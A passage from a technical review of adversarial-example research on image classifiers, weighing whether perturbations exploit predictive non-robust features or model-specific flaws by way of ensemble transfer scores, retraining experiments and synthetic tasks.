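Mouton and colleagues conclude that the new networks must be using non-robust features alone. That conclusion isn't justified for the tissue slides, where the targets were random, because the perturbations can leak robust features. The X-ray result may be stronger. The paper describes the whole training set as mislabelled, which suggests that the target was never the true class. With two classes, a random wrong class is always the other one, so the X-ray set would follow a fixed rule, as D_det does, and its robust features would push the new network towards the wrong class.

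### Whether the new model copies the old one

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. A new network, trained only on the 18,768 images that the first one got wrong, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set, compared with 43.7% for D_det.

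Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Even a model's errors contain information about what it has learned. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a field "frog", and a second model trained on that error can learn the same association. Engstrom and colleagues, who give this example, accept that features pass from one model to the other. They regard this as their own hypothesis in different words, because the second model would not work on new images if the first model's perturbations contained no useful features.

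A proof for a simple network supports both readings. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network with one hidden layer. If the N training images xₙ are nearly at right angles to one another, as is common in high dimensions, the trained network makes the same decisions as a linear function

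$$f(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle .$$

The inner product ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures how similar a new image z is to training image n, and the weights λₙ are all positive, so each training image shifts the decision towards its own label in proportion to its similarity to z. The gradient of f is the sum of the λₙyₙxₙ, so the strongest perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. This perturbation contains the class information that the network learned, although it may look like noise.

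A network retrained on the perturbed images with new labels tₙ decides according to

$$f_{adv}(z)=\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\lVert\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\rVert}.$$

The fraction on the left is the effect of the mislabelled images, where λ′ₙ are the weights from retraining. The term on the right is the original network's decision function, scaled by the budget. If the labels are random, the contributions on the left largely cancel. For a test image that is weakly similar to all the training images, the left side grows at most like d/N, where d is the number of inputs, while the right side grows like d/√N. With enough images, the new network therefore agrees with the old one. One version of the proof adds the perturbations to pure noise, so the new network can't learn from features already in the images, such as a horse in the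 background of a frog photograph labelled "horse". The same three researchers later extended the theory to wide networks in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024).

The theorem establishes agreement with the attacked network, whether or not that network is right. If the original labels had been random, retraining could reproduce an equally arbitrary boundary. In Wallace's example, a small network learned random labels for 32 random points in a plane, and a second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, got 23 of the 32 original points right, even though there was no feature of any data distribution for it to learn. It is therefore essential to test on images that the attacked network never saw, where copying its arbitrary boundary would not help.

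The proof also doesn't separate robust from non-robust features, so it leaves the leakage question to experiments like Goh's.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

A simple copying account predicts that any set of images labelled as the attacked network classifies them will pass on what it learned. Nakkiran constructed a set for which this fails. The attack minimises the loss

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

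where x′ is the perturbed image, f the attacked network, t its target class, and f₁ to f₁₀ the ten networks that the attack keeps on the true class y. In the linear model with a shared part u and a private part v₀, the attack at first moves the image against both. Once this lowers the ensemble's confidence, the ensemble's loss pushes the image back along u, so what remains is mostly v₀.

Transfer fell from 52.1% to 0.8% under the per-pixel limit, and from 82.5% to 1.7% when Nakkiran instead limited the change's overall length to 2.5.

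These rates count only predictions of the target class. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa, et al., 2021) found that even very similar networks can make different errors on the same perturbed image, and attributed this to networks using the same non-robust features to different degrees. The rate of targeted transfer could therefore be low even if non-robust features were present, so retraining is a useful second check.

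Nakkiran built a version of D_det from each attack and trained new networks. The table compares the results with those of Ilyas and colleagues.

| Perturbations in D_det | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, per-pixel limit | 23.7% | 40.4% |
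| Nakkiran, non-transferring, per-pixel limit | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD, length limit | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, length limit | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the non-transferring perturbations, the new networks learned to match the visible content to its wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this strengthens the link between transfer and features, because making perturbations non-transferable also prevented new networks from learning the classes from them. Across five architectures, they had already found that the better an architecture learned from D_det, the more often the original attack fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. They wrote that Nakkiran's result fits neatly onto the same trendline. It extends the pattern from changes in architecture to changes in the perturbation.

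Engstrom and colleagues also argued that ordinary PGD must add more than a faint trace of non-robust features, since their D_det network followed the perturbations more often than the visible content. Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD weaken this argument, because under the per-pixel limit the network followed the visible content more often (40.4% versus 23.7%). An accuracy of 23.7% is still far higher than a network that ignored the perturbations would reach, but which cue dominates evidently depends on details of the attack and the training.

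The drop to 2.5% is also hard to interpret. D_det sets the perturbation against the visible content, which could outweigh a weak but real feature in the perturbation and leave no sign of it in the test accuracy. Besides avoiding features of the target class, the attack rewards any change that makes the ensemble more confident in the true class, so it may add non-robust features of that class to an image with another label. In D_det, this would reinforce the wrong rule that the new network learns.

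A random-label version avoids both problems, because neither the visible content nor added features of the true class predict a random label. Crawford and colleagues included one when they repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10:

| Perturbations | Accuracy after D_rand | Accuracy after D_det |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The 11.3% is the most informative figure here because it is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The non-transferring perturbations therefore contained almost nothing that helped a new network recognise clean images, even without a competing cue. Crawford and colleagues still allow that some features may leak into such perturbations and could be difficult to remove completely.

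### Whether perturbations survive image transformations

Retraining needs a whole dataset, but Crawford and colleagues also used a test that works on individual images. During training, they randomly flipped and cropped the CIFAR-10 images, rotated them by up to 2° and varied their colours. This common practice, called data augmentation, encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. A perturbation that works through those features should therefore survive them too, while one that exploits an isolated flaw might not.

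Test images were perturbed by up to 16/255 toward randomly chosen wrong classes, transformed with the training augmentations, and fed back to the attacked network.

| Perturbation | Augmented after the attack | Target label | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | No | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary PGD | Yes | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | No | 98.1% | 2.4% |
| Non-transferring | Yes | 3.9% | 85.7% |

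The contrast is striking given how mild the augmentations are. It also adds a different kind of evidence from transfer, because it involves only the attacked network. Perturbations that don't transfer to other networks also fail on the network they were made for once the image changes slightly.

Part of the gap may come from the strength of the attacks. A budget of 3/255 was already enough for ordinary PGD to reduce a standard network's accuracy to 3.7%, so 16/255 is far more than it needs. In the linear model, an attack at ten times the minimum budget moves the attacked model's score from 3 to −27. If a transformation removed half of the perturbation's effect, the score would still be −12, well inside the target class. At 1.5 times the minimum budget, removing half of the effect would return the image to its source class. The non-transferring attack has to meet two opposing requirements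 within the same budget, so it may reach the target class by a smaller margin. Comparing perturbed images on which the attacked network is equally confident would help separate fragility from the effect of a smaller margin.

The attack's design may also partly explain the high rate of return to the source class. The attack rewards evidence for the true class in the other networks, and any evidence it adds could also affect the attacked network once the transformation has broken the part of the perturbation specific to that network.

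Crawford and colleagues suggest in a footnote that invariance to the training augmentations could be another measure of feature use, but they note that this requires augmentation during training and depends heavily on how strong the augmentation is. The choice of transformations also matters, as the biomedical experiments show. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on blurred, noisy, compressed and otherwise altered images. The networks trained only on perturbations had done well on clean images, but they usually fell to just above chance on the altered ones. The main exception was the chest X-rays. Useful features can therefore fail under changes that were absent from training, so a perturbation that doesn't survive an unfamiliar transformation may still have used data features.

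### From constructed perturbations to ordinary attacks

The score is meant for ordinary attacks, but the low-scoring perturbations in these experiments come from an attack that optimises against an ensemble. Crawford and colleagues note that the ensemble term in the loss itself encourages low scores, and they take the failed retraining as confirmation that the score correlates with generalisation. The experiment shows that perturbations designed not to affect other networks are nearly useless for learning the classes. However, it compares two extremes, and the attacks that produced them differ in more than their scores.

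An ordinary perturbation can also score low because it is short. In the linear model, the weakest successful attack has a divergence score of 0.005, but it moves the image a tenth of the way towards the other class along the shared direction u, from 3 to 2.4, where the other class lies at −3. Across thousands of images with random targets, these small shifts would all point towards the new labels. A new classifier could learn u from them, just as it could learn the strong input from a trace of 0.2. It would also learn the private direction v₀, but this would do little harm if clean images hardly vary along it. Retraining could then succeed even if every image in the set scored below the strictest cut-off.

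Nakkiran's perturbations would fail the same test because the attack removes most of the shared part. Two images with the same low score could therefore differ in whether they contain features a new model can learn.

Success with a whole set of images reveals little about any one image in it. If half of the perturbations in D_rand contained strong features and the other half were bugs, a new network could still learn from the useful half. The 62.0% result is compatible with a large minority of bugs, or with a mixture of features and flaws in every image. Failure is also ambiguous because, as Crawford and colleagues point out, perturbations may use too narrow a range of features for good generalisation, and the perturbed training images differ from clean ones.

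A direct test would be to sort ordinary PGD perturbations, all made with the same budget, by score, build equally large training sets from the low, middle and high scores with the same mix of source and target classes, and train a new network on each. If the low-scoring set gave an accuracy near 10% and accuracy rose steadily with the score, this would support reading the score as a measure of feature use in ordinary attacks. If the low-scoring set also gave good accuracy, the cut-offs would be labelling weak feature-based perturbations as bugs. Neither Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues report such a comparison.

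Even a positive result would apply mainly to models trained in a similar way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares the usefulness of robust and non-robust features under ordinary supervised classification and under three methods that don't rely on class labels in the usual way, namely contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, the worst relative usefulness across the four was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, although the two had looked almost equally useful in the supervised experiments of Ilyas and colleagues (0.854 and 0.823). Patterns that help many supervised classifiers may therefore be much less useful to a model that learns differently. Neither retraining with the same method nor an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds can reveal this.

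## Evidence from transfer between separately trained models

The ensemble score identifies data features only if separately trained models learn the same features and have different flaws. Retraining can't test this assumption because it only shows what a new network can learn from perturbations. Transfer experiments and direct comparisons of trained networks are better suited, and they reasonably support the assumption for convolutional image classifiers that differ only in their random seeds. They also reveal several other reasons why a perturbation may or may not transfer.

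### Architectures that learn from perturbations are also fooled by them

In reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues cited a comparison of five architectures that links transfer to features. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network of each architecture on the D_det set, which was made from a ResNet-50, and tested it on clean images. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of the same architectures. The architectures that were more accurate on clean images after training on D_det were also fooled more often by the attacks.

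A flaw shared by two architectures would let attacks transfer, but it would not help a network trained on D_det classify clean images. If shared flaws caused most transfer, we would have no obvious reason to expect transfer and clean accuracy to rise together. That they do rise together is therefore evidence that features account for much of the transfer between architectures.

This evidence is not conclusive, since there are only five data points and similarity to the ResNet-50 could affect both measurements. An architecture that closely resembles the ResNet-50 probably shares more of its features and flaws. The shared features would then raise its accuracy after training on D_det, while both the features and the flaws would raise its transfer rate. The comparison also averages over many images, so any single perturbation that transfers could still exploit a shared flaw.

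### How similar networks from different seeds are

Crawford and colleagues cite three studies for the claim that networks trained from different seeds reach very similar decision boundaries, but only one of the three measures the boundaries.

*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) compares the classes that separately trained networks assign to the same images. The researchers picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and took the plane through them in the space of possible images. Points between the three images are blends of them. They recorded the class that each network assigned to 2,500 points on the plane, and repeated this for 500 planes. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which two networks assign the same class. They compared five training runs of each architecture.

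| Architecture | Same class, ordinary training | Same class, with SAM | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| Vision transformer | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |

Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, agreed with one another most. Networks of the other two designs, which cut the image into patches, agreed less from run to run. Crawford and colleagues, who use ResNets, mention in a footnote that this finding supports their assumption for convolutional networks. Even so, two ResNet-18 networks disagreed on about one point in six.

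Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, made the ResNets agree more. The similarity of an ensemble's members before any attack may therefore depend on how they were trained.

Agreement also depends on network size. Somepalli and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the training images and used a ResNet-18 with about a sixth of the usual width, just wide enough to fit most of the training set. The class regions broke into many fragments that differed from run to run. An ensemble of such networks would be poor evidence of what the data contain.

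The planes pass through ordinary images, whereas an attack moves away from an image in a direction to which one network is unusually sensitive. Two networks could therefore agree on most blends of photographs and still be vulnerable in different directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) partly address this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, where they found that the boundaries of different models lay close together in arbitrary directions, including adversarial ones. They also estimated that the adversarial examples they studied span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant fraction of this space. Flaws specific to one model could lie in the part that is not shared.

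In the second study, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. Their average test accuracy was 94.42%, and Jordan estimates that their accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. The networks were almost equally accurate, but they did not all get the same images right. For example, 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% did so for another.

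Jordan also found that these errors were almost independent. If success on one of those two images did not affect the chance of success on the other, 21.97% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. In the whole test set, only five pairs of images departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

For the ensemble score, this independence is more informative than the equal accuracies. If half of the runs had learned some predictive pattern and the other half had not, each run would tend to classify the images that depend on the pattern correctly together or incorrectly together, so the errors would be correlated. Since Jordan found almost no correlation, the runs don't appear to fall into groups that rely on different features. However, this reasoning covers only patterns that a network needs to classify clean images. In the artificial task with 900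 weak inputs, a network that ignored 100 of them would lose almost no accuracy, so the omission would be hard to detect from its errors.

Accuracy also varied more between networks on unfamiliar images. Among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. Perturbed images also differ from the training images, although in another way, so networks may agree less on them than on clean photographs.

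The third study, *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), compared language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training followed a similar course for nearly all seeds, but the finished models often gave different answers to multiple-choice questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

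Two of the ten runs at the largest size became unstable during training and ended with unusually low accuracy. An ensemble of four models drawn at random from these ten would have a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the unstable runs.

Agreement was higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then choosing the same incorrect default answer. If so, the models agreed because of a shared fault and not because of something they had learned about the task.

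Model size may matter too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that larger language models trained from different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. Applying the ensemble score to language models would therefore require testing the assumption again for each model and task.

### Transfer within and between architectures

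If transfer depends on shared features, attacks should transfer most easily between networks of the same design, because those networks are likely to learn the same features. Waseda and colleagues confirmed this on three image datasets. For instance, attacks on a ResNet-18 fooled a ResNet-34 more often than they fooled networks from other families. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) covers all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models. Most of the more recent networks in that study had design elements that might confine transfer to their own family.

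But networks in the same family can also share flaws, as He and colleagues' DenseNet result may illustrate. Both accounts therefore predict a higher transfer rate within a family, and that higher rate alone can't justify calling a perturbation feature-based.

Transfer is also sometimes one-sided. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that perturbations made for VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made for Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG networks. This may seem odd if transfer comes from shared features, since VGG-16 and Inception-v2 have the same features in common whichever one the perturbation was made for.

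The linear model with shared and private parts suggests why attacks transfer better from some networks than from others. Suppose networks A and B have both learned the shared direction u, of length 1, while A's private part has length 1 and B's has length 3. An attack of length ε on A lowers B's score by ε/√2, or 0.71ε. An attack of the same length on B lowers A's score by only ε/√10, or 0.32ε, because most of it lies along B's private part. The less a network relies on its private part, the better its attacks transfer. VGG networks may rely less on theirs, since their attacks transferred best for every attack method in the comparison.

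Image models may expect inputs of different sizes, which can also affect comparisons between architectures. The same study found that resizing a perturbed image could greatly reduce transfer. A perturbation might therefore seem to exploit a flaw specific to one architecture only because resizing the image stopped it from working on another.

Transfer also depends on the perturbation's size relative to the attacked network's margin. Waseda and colleagues tried two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools a network. The resulting perturbations hardly transferred to other networks, and they failed even on a copy of the attacked network saved at epoch 80 of 100. By then the network had presumably learned nearly all the features it would use. The perturbations most likely failed because they moved inputs barely past the final network's decision boundary, so a slight difference in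 the boundary's position was enough to undo their effect.

Attacks that are better at fooling one network may transfer less well to others. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests this after comparing attack methods on several Inception networks, including two that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

### One perturbation, different mistakes

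A perturbation that transfers doesn't always produce the same wrong answer. Waseda and colleagues call it a "same mistake" when the second network gives the same wrong class as the first, and a "different mistake" when it gives another wrong class. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with a random target class, and fooled it on 4,586. A VGG-16 classified 3,910 of these perturbed images correctly, made the same mistake on 426 and made a different mistake on 250, so 37% of its mistakes differed from the ResNet-18's.

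Even more similar networks sometimes made different mistakes on the same attack. On STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, about 20% of single-step targeted attacks caused different mistakes in two networks with the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations made the networks share a mistake more often, but different mistakes stayed about as common or became more so.

Averaging the outputs hides much of this disagreement. In the earlier example, the ensemble outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for cat, dog and ship on a clean image of a cat. Suppose an attacker targets "dog" and each of the four members stays just as confident, whichever class it chooses.

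| Members' answers after the attack | Average output (cat, dog, ship) | Score from divergences | Score from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four "dog" | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 1 | 1 |
| Two "dog", two "ship" | (0.05, 0.475, 0.475) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Two "dog", two "cat" | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| One "dog", one "ship", two "cat" | (0.475, 0.2625, 0.2625) | 0.24 | 0.49 |

An ensemble whose predictions split evenly between two wrong classes scores almost as high as one in which every model predicts the target. The average in the second row also looks like the output of four models that each divide their probability between dog and ship, but every model is confident, and half of them predict a different class from the other half.

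A perturbation that contains real features of a dog may not make every model in an ensemble predict "dog", because one image can contain features of two classes and networks may weigh them differently. A split ensemble therefore may not show that a perturbation lacks real features. Waseda and colleagues tested this possibility by attacking two networks at once, with a separate random target class for each, and adding the two losses together. For more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images, a single perturbation with an overall length of at most 1.0 made each network predict its own target.

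They then trained new networks on these images, once with the first network's targets as labels and once with the second's, and tested them on clean images, where guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Networks attacked together | Labels for retraining | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | The ResNet-18's targets | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | The VGG-16's targets | 10.2% | 71.0% |
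| Two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | The first network's targets | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights | The second network's targets | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In the last two rows, the attacked networks differed only through randomness in training, such as the order of the images. Yet one perturbation could push them towards different classes, and new networks could learn both classes from it. Networks trained the same way can therefore weigh features quite differently. The attack was designed to exploit such differences, so ordinary perturbations may exploit them much less often.

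Waseda and colleagues count the new ResNet-18's 10.2% as above chance, but it is practically the same as guessing. A new VGG-16 trained on the same images and labels reached 71.0%. Robust features that leaked into the images are an unlikely source of that accuracy, because the ResNet-18 should have been able to learn them too. Unless the ResNet-18's training failed, the perturbations contained patterns that predict the classes but that only the VGG-16 readily learns. An ensemble of ResNets might hardly respond to such patterns, and its low score would then wrongly suggest a bug.

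When the models in an ensemble disagree about a perturbed input, the perturbation may contain a mixture of real features or may just disrupt each network in a different way. The disagreement is equally compatible with both explanations, and Waseda and colleagues don't claim that features explain every case in which models make different mistakes. Retraining on perturbations that split an ordinary ensemble, whose models differ only in their random seeds, would help to distinguish the two.

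### Ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

Besides varying the random seed, developers can deliberately train the members of an ensemble to differ, so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the rest. DVERGE, a training method from 2020, does this, as does a method based on Fourier transforms presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. If the members rely on different non-robust features, a perturbation that fools one member but not the rest may still exploit features of the data.

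In the artificial task, the 900 weak inputs can be divided into five groups of 180, with each of five networks using only its own group. The average of 180 inputs has the same sign as the label in 91% of cases, so every network is a fairly good classifier, and the five together are as accurate as before. An attacker who targets the first network moves each of its 180 inputs by 0.2 against the label and leaves the other 720 unchanged, since they don't affect that network. This changes the average of the 180 inputs from 0.1y to −0.1y and reverses its correlation with the label. The perturbation works entirely through a non-robust feature, but it doesn't affect the other four networks, and its score is 0.

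When four ordinary networks that use all 900 inputs equally receive the same perturbed input, their average moves from 0.1y to 0.06y. This is a fifth of the way to the other class, so the score is above 0. The data and the perturbation are the same as before, so the score depends on the ensemble as well as the perturbation. Scores from two studies are comparable only if their ensembles were built in similar ways.

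### A shared response can involve robust features

An attacker can also target what many models have in common. Waseda and colleagues repeated their attack on the ResNet-18 but required the perturbation to fool a DenseNet-121 as well. The attack then failed to fool the ResNet-18 on 1,988 of the 5,000 images, up from 414. But 28% of the successful perturbations caused the same mistake in a VGG-16, which the attack did not use, compared with 9% before. Waseda and colleagues reason that the second network forces the attack to stop relying on features that only the ResNet-18 uses. The number of perturbations that caused a different mistake in the VGG-16 fell from 250 to 216, although their share of the successful perturbations rose from 5.5% to 7.2%.

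*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that perturbations made against several models also shifted the choices of people who saw each image only briefly. This is stronger evidence that the perturbations contain real class information than transfer to another network would be, because people did not learn from the same training set and there is no reason to expect them to share a convolutional network's accidental flaws. The paper also describes the appearance of features meaningful to people as consistent with perturbations carrying true information about the target class.

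But a pattern that people respond to may not be a non-robust feature. A perturbation can add faint contours or textures that are typical of the target class, and these may be weak versions of features that people normally use. The experiment doesn't show that people would regard the perturbed image as belonging to the target class, because the viewing time was short and someone with longer to look may still recognise the original object.

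Models can also agree because the perturbation changed a robust feature. In the artificial task, the attack weakens the strong input but can't reverse it. In an already ambiguous photograph, a comparable shift in a robust feature might change every model's answer. The resulting high ensemble score would correctly indicate that the perturbation had altered features of the data, but it wouldn't show that those features were non-robust.

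Adversarially trained networks offer a partial check because they rely less on non-robust features. If a perturbation made for an ordinary network strongly changes the predictions of an ordinary ensemble but barely changes those of an adversarially trained one, non-robust features are the more likely explanation. If the predictions of both ensembles shift towards the target class, the perturbation has probably changed robust features as well.

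### What each choice of ensemble can test

An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds tests whether a perturbation depends on chance details of one training run. If the perturbation strongly affects the ensemble, those details can't be the whole explanation, but the cause could still be a flaw that this architecture and training set produce every time.

Adding networks with other architectures tests whether transfer depends on the architecture. If networks with several architectures all move towards the target class, the cause can't be a flaw specific to one architecture. If only networks with the attacked model's architecture do, the pattern might be such a flaw or a predictive feature that other architectures fail to learn, as the gap between 10.2% and 71.0% suggests. Retraining a network with the attacked model's architecture on the perturbations could help distinguish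 between these explanations.

Neither choice protects against peculiarities of the training images. In their experiments with wrong labels, Somepalli and colleagues gave the same images the same wrong labels in every run. ResNet-18 networks of normal width learned these labels and placed the mislabelled images well inside regions of the wrong class. A perturbation that pushed a similar, correctly labelled image into such a region could fool networks trained from every seed, and perhaps of every architecture, without using any pattern that holds across the data distribution.

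Training each member on a separate sample of images would expose this, because the other members would not have been trained on the mislabelled picture. However, the models would be less accurate. Dividing CIFAR-10 among an attacked model and four others would leave 10,000 training images for each, and when Jordan removed 80% of the training set, average accuracy fell from 94.4% to about 87.5%. With so little data, some members might not learn the feature that the perturbation changes, and their weak response would look like evidence of a bug.

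## Evidence from synthetic tasks with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the patterns that predict each class in photographs, so experiments on CIFAR-10 can't directly check whether an ensemble correctly identifies what a perturbation exploits. In a synthetic task, researchers write the rule that produces the inputs and labels, so they know which patterns are predictive. The tasks below suggest that an ensemble can misidentify a model's flaw as a predictive feature, or the reverse. However, these studies measured transfer at most, not the ensemble score.

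### A flaw learned from wrong labels

Nakkiran designed a task with two kinds of image, all-white and all-black, each the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Every pixel value is 1 in a white image and −1 in a black one, plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. One image in ten has the wrong label. A classifier that averages the pixel values and checks the sign gets the colour right even if an attacker changes every value by almost 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changing each value by 0.01, a tenth of the maximum noise, was enough to flip its answer on almost all test images.

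After one pass through the training data, the network was still robust. Nakkiran suggests that it learned the colour first and then had to fit the mislabelled images, which requires an output that changes steeply. With 3,072 values per image, a typical white image is about 111 units from a black one in straight-line distance, but only about 4.5 from another white one. To label one white image "black" and its neighbours "white", the network must change its output over a distance about 25 times shorter than the distance between black and white images.

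But steepness around the mislabelled images can't be the whole explanation. A change of 0.01 per value moves an image by at most 0.55 units, an eighth of the way to a typical mislabelled neighbour. A classifier could give the wrong label only within a radius of 1 around each mislabelled image and classify by colour everywhere else. It would fit every label and still withstand the attack on almost every new image. The ResNet-18 must therefore have spread the effect of the wrong labels much further than was necessary to fit them.

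In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) found a similar gap between theory and practice. They proved that any classifier that fits randomly mislabelled data becomes vulnerable once the training set is large enough. For images of handwritten digits, the training set size needed for this guarantee is a number hundreds of digits long, yet networks are already vulnerable after training on 50,000 images. They argue that the biases of the network and its training amplify the effect. Their experiments also suggest that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones at the same rate, so Nakkiran's task may exaggerate what happens with ordinary datasets.

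Nakkiran claims that this task has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. But under the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, the fragile network's own output is a useful non-robust feature if the network classifies most clean images correctly, because the output then correlates with the label and a tiny perturbation reverses that correlation. Nakkiran calls this definition vacuous because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that matches it on all the data. The vulnerability is therefore a known bug only if we require more of a feature than correlation with the label.

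Nakkiran did not test whether perturbations made for one of these networks fool another. They might, as with Somepalli and colleagues' mislabelled images, because every network has to fit the same thousand or so wrong labels. The score would then be misleadingly high. But networks with different starting weights could instead fit the wrong labels in different ways, and the score would then correctly be low.

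One could test this by attacking a single network with a budget of 0.01 and computing the score with two ensembles, one trained on the same images as the attacked network and the other on newly generated images. Both ensembles would use new seeds.

| Score, same training images | Score, new training images | Likely source of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Chance details of one training run |
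| High | Low | The particular mislabelled images |
| High | High | A tendency of the architecture or training method |

Crawford and colleagues' ensembles correspond to the first column, so their method could not distinguish the last two cases from a real feature. Unlike with CIFAR-10, new images can be generated as needed for this task. Networks trained for only one pass over the data would be a useful control. The perturbation should hardly affect them, since it barely changes the colour.

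### A feature that only one kind of model uses

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case that could produce the opposite error. They first trained two models to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The linear model adds up weighted pixel values, and the quadratic model can also use the products of pairs of pixels. Both were over 98% accurate, and perturbations with an overall length of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

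Some vulnerability in this task comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues also shifted each digit along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, again by a length of 4. They made this perturbation without using a model, so it can't exploit a flaw specific to one model.

| Model | Accuracy, clean digits | Accuracy, shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
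| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shift would be a good test case for the ensemble score because its origin is known. The convolutional network still classified three quarters of the shifted digits correctly. An ensemble of such networks might therefore give many of them low scores, even though the perturbation consists entirely of a difference between the classes.

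The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that they have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. If the values are always 0.5 or −0.5, the product of the two pixels is −0.25 for every 3 and 0.25 for every 7, which makes it a perfect predictor for the quadratic model. The linear model can't use the product, and if each pixel is positive half the time in both classes, neither pixel nor any weighted sum of the two predicts the class.

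Both models remained vulnerable, but to different perturbations. An attack on the linear model changes the rest of the digit, which the quadratic model can ignore. An attack on the quadratic model changes the sign of one centre pixel. (It must change only one, because flipping both, as Tramèr and colleagues describe, would leave the product unchanged.) With the values above, this change has a length of 1, a quarter of the earlier budget. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, and fooling both models required combining the two perturbations.

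The attack on the quadratic model reverses the best predictor in the data, so its failure on the linear model doesn't make it a bug. Whether the ensemble score wrongly indicates a bug depends on which models are in the ensemble. Other quadratic models would presumably also learn the product, so an ensemble built as Crawford and colleagues recommend should give a score near 1. An ensemble of linear models would score about 0. If an ensemble had two models of each kind, all fully confident, and the attack switched the quadratic models to the wrong class but left the linear models' outputs unchanged, the score would be about 0.31 when computed from divergences or 0.56 from distances.

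The example also shows that robustness depends on how the perturbation's size is limited. Reversing the sign of a pixel with value 0.5 requires changing that pixel by more than 0.5. The product is therefore fragile under a limit on the perturbation's overall length but completely robust under a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

### Features that share dimensions

In both of these tasks, the network has room to represent everything it needs. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied networks without enough room. A layer's output is a list of numbers, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it represents more than two features, some of their directions must overlap. In this arrangement, called superposition,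 changing one feature also changes the values the network computes for others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if the overlapping features are rarely present together, but an attacker can create combinations that ordinary inputs don't contain. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggested a link between interference and adversarial examples, and Gorton and Lewis later found that superposition can control robustness in toy models.

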